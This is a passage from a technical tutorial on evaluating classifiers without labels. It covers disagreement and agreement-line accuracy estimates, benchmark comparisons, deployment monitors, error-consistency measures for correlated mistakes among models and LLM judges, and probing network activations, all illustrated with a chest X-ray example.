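Two networks trained from different random seeds will disagree on some images, and counting the disagreements requires no labels. If each network is wrong on 10% of images, they could disagree on from 0% (if they make the same errors) to 20% (if they have no errors in common). Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is often close to the error rate.

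They proved that the two are equal, averaged over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated class by class. Take every image on which a share q of the runs answers "pneumonia". Calibration means that a share q of these images really shows pneumonia. Two runs picked at random disagree on such an image if one says yes and the other no, which has probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

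Sick patients make up a share q of the group, and a single run errs on each with probability 1 − q. Healthy patients make up the remaining 1 − q, and the run errs on each with probability q. The error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. With q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. Since they match for every value of q, they match over the whole dataset. The argument extends to more classes, and the gap between the two rates is at most the ensemble's calibration error summed over classes.

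In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained on separate halves of the data from different starting points had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. When the networks shared their training data and differed only in their starting point, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%. Sharing the data avoids the need for a second training set, but here it made disagreement underestimate the error by three percentage points. The gap can be much wider, as with D'Amour and Heller's ResNet-50 copies, which were wrong on 74% of ObjectNet but disagreed on only 51%.

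Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular. The ensemble has to be calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version, though they thought calibration was a safe assumption on in-distribution data.

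Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration holds by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration is therefore least reliable when an evaluator most needs it. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theorem does not explain.

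Their shorter proof also shows that disagreement is a form of confidence. The expected disagreement rate can be computed from the ensemble's votes alone, and it is the error the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. Similar figures from ATC and disagreement for a hospital are therefore weaker support than similar figures from two independent measurements would be.

At the second hospital, two training runs of the X-ray network give different predictions for 18% of the images, so this method estimates its accuracy at 82%.

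### Accuracy on the line and agreement on the line

With many networks instead of two, an evaluator can look for a pattern across them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy at home. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the networks' design, training time or amount of training data. The line is straightest after a change of scale:

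$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{home}}) + b$$

Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the smoothing formula. When the linear relationship holds and its slope is positive, the network that performs best on data from the original source is also the best choice for the new data. But finding a and b requires labels from the new source.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often pairs of networks agree at home and on the new data, and these points also lay on a line, with nearly the same a and b. Agreement needs no labels, so the procedure is as follows:

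1. Run all the networks on both datasets and record how often each pair agrees on each.
2. Convert the agreement rates with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line to them.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Insert each network's home accuracy into the line and read off its accuracy on the new data.

For CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

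A refinement called ALine-D also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. Write v for a network's converted home accuracy and u for its unknown converted accuracy on the new data. Every pair of networks i and j then gives one equation:

$$\frac{u_i+u_j}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}^{\text{new}}_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{v_i+v_j}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}^{\text{home}}_{ij})\right)$$

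Three networks are enough to solve for the unknowns, and using more makes the solution more stable. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for, and the last three columns are average errors in percentage points.

| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
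| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

ALine-D is accurate to about two points where the linear relationship holds. Where it doesn't, the low R² for agreement provides a warning that the other estimators lack. This warning can fail, because it is also computed from unlabelled data and Garg's theorem therefore applies to it. The two teams also differ on iWildCam, where Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation.

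Camelyon17 is the closest of these to the X-ray example, since its tissue images come from different hospitals. Networks with the same accuracy on images from the original hospitals had very different accuracies on images from the new one, so neither line was very useful.

The second hospital has one network rather than dozens, but its developer could supply copies saved during training. Baek and colleagues tried this with a single ResNet, and their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The method is limited to neural networks because for other models, such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope from the accuracy line.

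### When better home accuracy goes with worse new accuracy

The line relating home accuracy to accuracy on new data can also slope downwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on several real datasets, networks could do well on new data only with some loss of home accuracy. Choosing the network with the best home accuracy then misses the best ones for the new source. The pneumonia classifiers of Zech's team showed this pattern when pneumonia was much more common at one training hospital than at the other.

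Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels, together with features irrelevant to the class, can be enough to reverse the relation. To fit a wrongly labelled X-ray, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the image. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly on new X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, where such details follow the same pattern as in training, but much more at a hospital where they don't.

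### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

Most of these methods were first tested on a few familiar datasets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten algorithms much more broadly, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. For each test set, it reports the rank correlation between an algorithm's scores and the models' true accuracies, so it doesn't test how close the estimated accuracies are to the true ones.

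ATC, the agreement line, neighbourhood invariance and COTT did best overall of the ten algorithms. Neighbourhood invariance makes slightly altered copies of each new image and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same, much like the darkening test but without labels. COTT compares the mix of classes the model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the original data, and applies a threshold as ATC does. The table gives the rank correlations for these four and the mean for all ten.

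| Test set | What changes | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement line | COTT | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.712 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.705 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.633 |
| ObjectNet | Camera position | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.845 | 0.620 |
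| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.576 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-S | Style | 0.961 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.987 | 0.559 |
| PACS | Style | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.636 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Data collection | 0.717 | 0.766 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Data collection | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.507 |
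| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.742 | 0.859 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.485 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.617 | 0.530 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 0.473 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.841 | 0.235 | 0.433 | 0.874 | 0.451 |
| STL-10 | Data collection | 0.718 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.449 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.964 | 0.299 | 0.859 | 0.955 | 0.435 |
| CINIC-10 | Data collection | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.409 |
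| VLCS | Data collection | 0.472 | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.457 | 0.335 |
| iWildCam | Camera position | 0.669 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.328 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Time | −0.095 | 0.556 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.328 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | 0.983 | −0.538 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet-A | Images chosen to be hard | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.197 | 0.530 | 0.270 |
| Amazon | Reviewers | 0.749 | – | 0.810 | 0.640 | 0.245 |
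| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 0.185 |
| TerraInc | Camera position | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0.157 |
| CivilComments | Demographics | 0.806 | – | 0.818 | 0.537 | 0.115 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.219 | −0.194 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 0.059 |
| CelebA | Demographics | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | Demographics | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.248 |

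Yu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms mostly do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The means somewhat understate performance, partly because one algorithm's scores are in reverse order on most datasets. The agreement line exceeds 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective algorithm, on 20 of the 29 datasets, and ATC does so on 19. But their failures include the two datasets that most resemble the hospital's problem. On Camelyon17, the agreement line tended to rank worse models higher.

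CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and the test set consists of ill women, the group on which models usually do worst. The only algorithm that worked there, with a correlation of 0.782, measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's representation. The other two subgroup sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, were almost as hard. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks learn to link hair colour with sex and then confidently misclassify blond men. Small or one-sided groups alone do not cause the failure. When Yu and colleagues tested each class of PACS separately, with no such misleading link, the algorithms worked about as well as on the whole set.

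The benchmark also bears on the dispute over calibration. Calibration was much worse on ImageNet-R and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) than on in-distribution data, and RxRx1 was the worse of the two. Yet the agreement line ranked the models well on both, with correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. This fits Kirsch and Gal's finding that calibration does not explain why agreement works. But the simpler method of reading the error rate directly from disagreement was off by 8.7 points on RxRx1 in Baek's tests, while ALine-D was off by 0.3.

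Another group of measures looks at how the answers spread over the classes, since a failing network may confidently put almost everything in one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found that measures combining confidence with this spread did best, above all the nuclear norm. For n images and k classes it is

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

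where P is the table of predicted probabilities and ‖P‖\* the sum of its singular values. If the X-ray network is fully confident in every answer, the score is 1 when it calls half of the 1,000 images pneumonia, 0.89 when it calls 100 of them pneumonia, and 0.71 when it calls none. A perfect network would therefore lose marks at a hospital where only 10% of patients are ill. Deng and colleagues report that the measure copes with moderate imbalance between classes but may not with severe imbalance. In ODP-Bench it exceeded 0.7 on only seven of the 29 sets.

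Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the first will fail. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) cautions that the resulting rankings of performance across domains are only as reliable as the second model's predictions of those failures.

### Alarms for a network in use

Once the second hospital starts using the network, it may care less about the network's exact accuracy than about whether that accuracy has dropped. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the images change, even if the network remains accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M to raise an alarm only when a change reduces accuracy.

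The developer trains the network with a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each image instead of a single one. For a batch of images, the monitor draws many alternative sets of answers from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's ordinary answers. It repeats this for many batches of home images. In use, it computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if the rate is in, say, the top 5% of the home values. With weekly batches and no change in the data, this gives two or three false alarms a year.

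The monitor needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps when privacy rules prevent the first hospital from sharing its images. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Camelyon17, on heart disease data from several hospitals and on hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. It rarely raised an alarm when accuracy had not fallen, and it detected harmful shifts about as well as existing methods. Their guarantees necessarily depend on assumptions about the shift, and the monitor misses errors on which all the alternative answers agree. Newer work, such as *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026), tries to predict disagreement between models from one model's representation.

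### Labelling 200 images

The second hospital now has two estimates, 78% from ATC and 82% from disagreement. To check them, a radiologist labels a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 images. The network is right on 142 of them, or 71%. The standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200), or 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 77%.

Both estimates were too high. The 78% estimate is just outside the interval, and chance could explain part of its error, but chance is a poor explanation for the 11-point gap between 71% and 82%.

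The labels also help explain why the estimates were wrong. Suppose 44 of the 200 images are below the ATC threshold and the network is right on 20 of them. It must then be wrong on 34 of the 156 images above the threshold. On the original data, correct answers below the threshold were as common as errors above it. Here there are 14 more errors above it, which accounts for the whole seven-point gap. The disagreement estimate failed because the two runs often give the same wrong answer, which doesn't count as a disagreement.

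On mild shifts, ATC and ALine-D often estimate accuracy to within two points. On harder shifts they can be off by 10 points or more, and the hospital can't be sure beforehand which kind of shift it has. Labelling a random sample of 200 images gives an estimate with a margin of about six points, whatever the shift. Halving that margin would take about 800 labels. If the radiologist labelled only the images the network was least sure of, the estimate would probably be too low.

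Two hundred labels are too few to judge small groups, because accuracy measured on 20 portable images would have a standard error of about 10 points. The hospital should also avoid using the same labels both to choose between networks and to report the chosen network's accuracy, because that network may have scored highest by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the rarest group had only two validation images and a network could be selected for getting both right by chance. Across the study's experiments, the selected networks did significantly worse on test data than on validation data.

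## Comparing which mistakes two models make

At the second hospital, the disagreement between two training runs gave too high an estimate of accuracy, because the runs often made the same errors. An evaluator who has labels can measure this overlap directly by recording which images each model gets wrong.

Suppose the first hospital considers buying a second pneumonia network to check the target network. On the 1,000 labelled images, the target network is 90% accurate and the second network is 85% accurate.

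| | Second network right | Second network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target network right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Target network wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The accuracies alone don't determine the four numbers inside the table, since even equally accurate networks can fail on different images. These two networks give the same diagnosis for 870 patients, but that diagnosis is wrong for 60 of them. If doctors re-examine only the 130 patients on whom the networks disagree, they will find 40 of the target network's 100 errors and miss the other 60. If the errors were unrelated, the networks would share only 15 of them (10% of 150), and the doctors would find the other 85.

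### Error consistency

Two accurate networks match on most images simply because both are usually right. To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how well two people's ratings agree. They called the result error consistency. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their accuracies. Then

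$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For the two X-ray networks, $c_{exp}$ is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78%, and $c_{obs}$ is 87%, so κ is 0.09/0.22, or about 0.41. A κ of 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 is the overlap expected by chance, and a negative value means less overlap than chance.

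In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ by imagining that the second model copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. κ equals that share if the models are equally accurate; otherwise, it also depends on the gap between their accuracies. The X-ray networks' κ of 0.41 corresponds to copying on half of the images.

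A gap in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Two networks with accuracies of 90% and 85% can be both right or both wrong on at most 95% of images, so their κ cannot exceed 0.77. If one model makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of which errors the other makes.

κ is also imprecise on small samples. For the X-ray networks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.49 with 1,000 images, and would run from about 0.22 to 0.59 with 200. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images, hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%, because very accurate models leave few errors to compare. They re-analysed a well-known comparison of 52 image networks with people and found that every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking.

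### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to test whether networks that recognise objects about as accurately as people also fail on the same pictures. Ten people and 16 ImageNet networks sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. In one test, which used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The errors of CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, matched those of ResNet-50 (κ = 0.711) far more closely than those of people (κ = 0.066).

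The team concluded that networks and people probably use different strategies. Shared errors would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, since two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. Later work suggests that part of the gap comes from the images rather than the strategy. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, 2026) blurred the test images before giving them to an existing network. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, close to the 0.43 between people, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. They argue that the eye passes on little fine detail in a fifth of a second, so blurring gives the network roughly what people saw.

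In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group parts into wholes. For one task, naming the object in a black silhouette, they had ten people's individual answers, so they could calculate κ. The average κ between two people, 0.489, served as the human ceiling. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the ceiling. The table shows a selection of the models.

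| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 are equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 fails on much the same silhouettes as people and ViT-B/16 mostly doesn't. The order of the leading models is uncertain because the test had only 80 silhouettes. The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of grouping, because the models ranked quite differently across the four tasks, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

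Human results also depend on how the experiment is run. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures under four viewing conditions. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and six models beat them. A hospital that compares a network with radiologists should therefore give the radiologists the time and screens they have at work.

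A high κ between a network and people can be undesirable. If the network fails on the same X-rays as radiologists, a radiologist who reviews its answers will miss more of its errors.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

When there are more than two classes, two models that are both wrong can give different answers, and κ doesn't measure whether they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. For the X-ray networks, the first rate is 60 out of 190, or 32%, and the second is necessarily 100% because there are only two classes.

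Even two runs of the same model can fail on the same items but give different wrong answers. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on a visual task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, but when two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence only 42% to 74% of the time. An evaluator should therefore compare the κ between two such models with the κ between repeated runs of one model, rather than with 1.

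Different language models also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

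On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers even after the team allowed for such factors. However, random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. Two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong, and such cases would make up a larger share of their apparent errors as they improved.

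Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the formula for κ so that different wrong answers count as disagreement and confidence matters. Their measure, called CAPA, replaces $c_{obs}$ with the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c^{p}_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

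Here D is the set of questions, and the inner sum runs over the options o for question x. If every question has k options, the chance level is

$$c^{p}_{exp} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option. The rest of the formula is the same as for κ. With two options and full confidence in every answer, CAPA equals κ.

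Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models as judges of other models' answers. Nine judges graded 39 models without an answer key and gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Controlling for the graded models' accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

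*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found similar overlap in a larger group of 67 models, which all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This is 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, though with only 17 cases the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A vote among the models could not have solved any of those problems.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that the right-or-wrong records of 32 model judges contained only about as much information as two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and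 Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### Why two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple form of one model checking another, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. They define false agreement (FA) as the share of false claims that both models accept. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ now stand for the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, then

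$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The X-ray networks have error rates of 10% and 15% over all images, so the first term is 1.5%. They share errors on 6% of images, so the second term is 4.5% and ρ is 0.42. The overlap could not exceed 10%, the lower of the two error rates.

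A less correlated partner may help little if it is also less accurate. If the hospital replaced its second network with an equally accurate one that had a ρ of 0.32, the shared errors would fall from 6% to 4.9% of images. If the replacement had the same ρ but were only 80% accurate, they would fall only to 5.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion weights, on five datasets. They obtained each model's verdicts both from its own yes-or-no answers and from a probe trained on its activations. The probes might have made more independent errors, since models can give correlated answers without having correlated activations. Because the models tended to answer yes, the team adjusted the threshold for each model's answers so that both methods classified the same number of claims as true. The table gives averages for two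 kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between them.

| Source of the verdicts | False agreement | Expected if unrelated | Due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Mass-mean probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
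| Logistic probes | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Reading the activations reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because accuracy was higher. The errors of the mass-mean probes were at least as correlated as those of the matched answers, with a ρ of 0.28 against 0.25. The comparison also favours the probes because they had learned from labelled claims, while the models answered without such training.

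Pairing models from different families helped little. With mass-mean probes, ρ averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more from measuring a particular pair's shared errors than from knowing who developed the models.

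### A lower bound without labels

Measuring shared errors normally requires labels, but contradictions can prove that some shared errors exist even without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

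Suppose that in ten of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true one. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true statement. Without labels, an evaluator can't distinguish these four from pairs where the models agree on the truth.

There is also an upper bound, but it is loose. Any statement that both models accept might be false, so false agreement could be as high as the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. If the true statement is also the only one both models accept in 80 of the remaining pairs, the upper bound is 90%. Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabelled answers can't narrow the range between the two bounds without further assumptions, because swapping which statement is true in a pair would leave every answer unchanged.

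The share of false agreement that the floor covers depends on the kind of errors the models make. For the models' unadjusted answers, it covered 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, partly because a model that tends to answer yes often contradicts itself. After the threshold adjustment, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. For probes, it ranged from 5% to 77%. Probes trained on both statements of each pair seldom accept both, and their shared errors more often involve accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

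The floor isn't useful for comparing ordinary X-ray classifiers. Such a classifier's probabilities for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" add up to 1, so it can't accept both, and the floor is zero however many errors two of these networks share. A model that judges written statements about an X-ray one at a time could contradict itself, but each pair of statements must still contain exactly one true statement. "This patient has pneumonia" and "This patient has a collapsed lung" would not work because both can be true.

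The floor also doesn't show which claims are the remaining shared errors. To look for them, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be false. With mass-mean probes, a classifier trained on both models' activations for labelled examples from the same dataset reached an AUROC of 0.82, but this fell to about 0.64 on datasets it had not seen. Using only one model's activations worked as well.

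A simpler score uses only the confidence of the less certain probe and needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUROC was 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. Of the tenth of agreed claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Doctors with time to check more than the 130 disputed X-rays could likewise move on to the agreed ones on which either network was least confident. They would still miss cases where both networks are confidently wrong, which could happen if both had learned to recognise the same hospital's metal token.

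## Reading what the layers encode, and whether it is used

If two X-ray networks have both learned to recognise a hospital's metal token, an evaluator may never discover this from their answers alone. An evaluator who can record a network's activations can run two more tests. A probe tests whether a layer contains particular information, such as the type of scanner that took the image. An intervention changes that information inside the network to see whether the diagnosis changes too.

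### Training a probe

The first hospital wants to know whether its network can tell portable scanners from fixed ones. Portable images tend to show sicker patients, so a network could raise its home score by treating the scanner as a sign of illness. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect images with a known scanner type. Image files usually record it, so nobody has to label them by hand.
2. Choose a layer. A language model has a separate representation for each token (a word or part of a word), so the evaluator also has to choose a position, often the last token before the answer.
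3. Freeze the network's weights, run every image through it and save the activations of the chosen layer.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the scanner type from the saved activations.
5. Test the probe on images it has not seen, first from the home source and then from a shifted one.

The usual choice is a linear probe:

$$\phi(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the representation, w holds one weight for each activation, b is an offset, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, because if the network's own weights could change too, the network might learn the property during the test.

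The choice of images also matters. Only a tenth of the first hospital's images come from portable scanners, so a probe that always predicted "fixed" would be right 90% of the time. And if portable images show pneumonia more often, the probe might detect illness instead of scanner type. The evaluator therefore collects 2,000 images from eight portable and eight fixed scanners, with 500 for each combination of scanner type and diagnosis. A linear probe trained on 1,600 of them gets the scanner type right for 94% of the other 400.

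### Controls for a probe

A probe is itself a learning program, so a high score may reflect the probe's own learning more than what the layer encodes. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language network from 2018. As a control, they also trained probes on random tags, giving each distinct word one tag that it kept in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

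| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it can memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

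In the X-ray example, the evaluator assigns random types to scanners instead of words. Each random group contains half the scanners of each real type, and there are 16 scanners in all. The retrained probe scores 70%, where guessing would give 50%, so it can partly recognise individual scanners, but not well enough to explain the 94% it scores on the real types. Its selectivity is the difference, 24 points. A more direct check is to train on 12 of the scanners and test on the other four, since memorising scanners does not help with new ones.

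The evaluator should also probe an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights pass on much of the input. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's two context layers with an untrained one, a linear probe for parts of speech was still 96.3% accurate, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. By accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to the second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained layer, 26.0 for the first and 31.4 for the second, which suggests that probes on the second layer relied least on recognising words. ELMo's first layer therefore represents parts of speech better if judged by accuracy, but its second does if judged by selectivity.

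The easiest control is to train the same linear classifier on the raw pixels, or on the image's average brightness. If brightness alone identified the scanner 93% of the time, we would learn very little about the network from the probe's 94%. If the classifier instead reached 77% on the pixels and 81% on an untrained network's features, then training has made the scanner type easier to read, though perhaps only as a by-product of learning about lungs.

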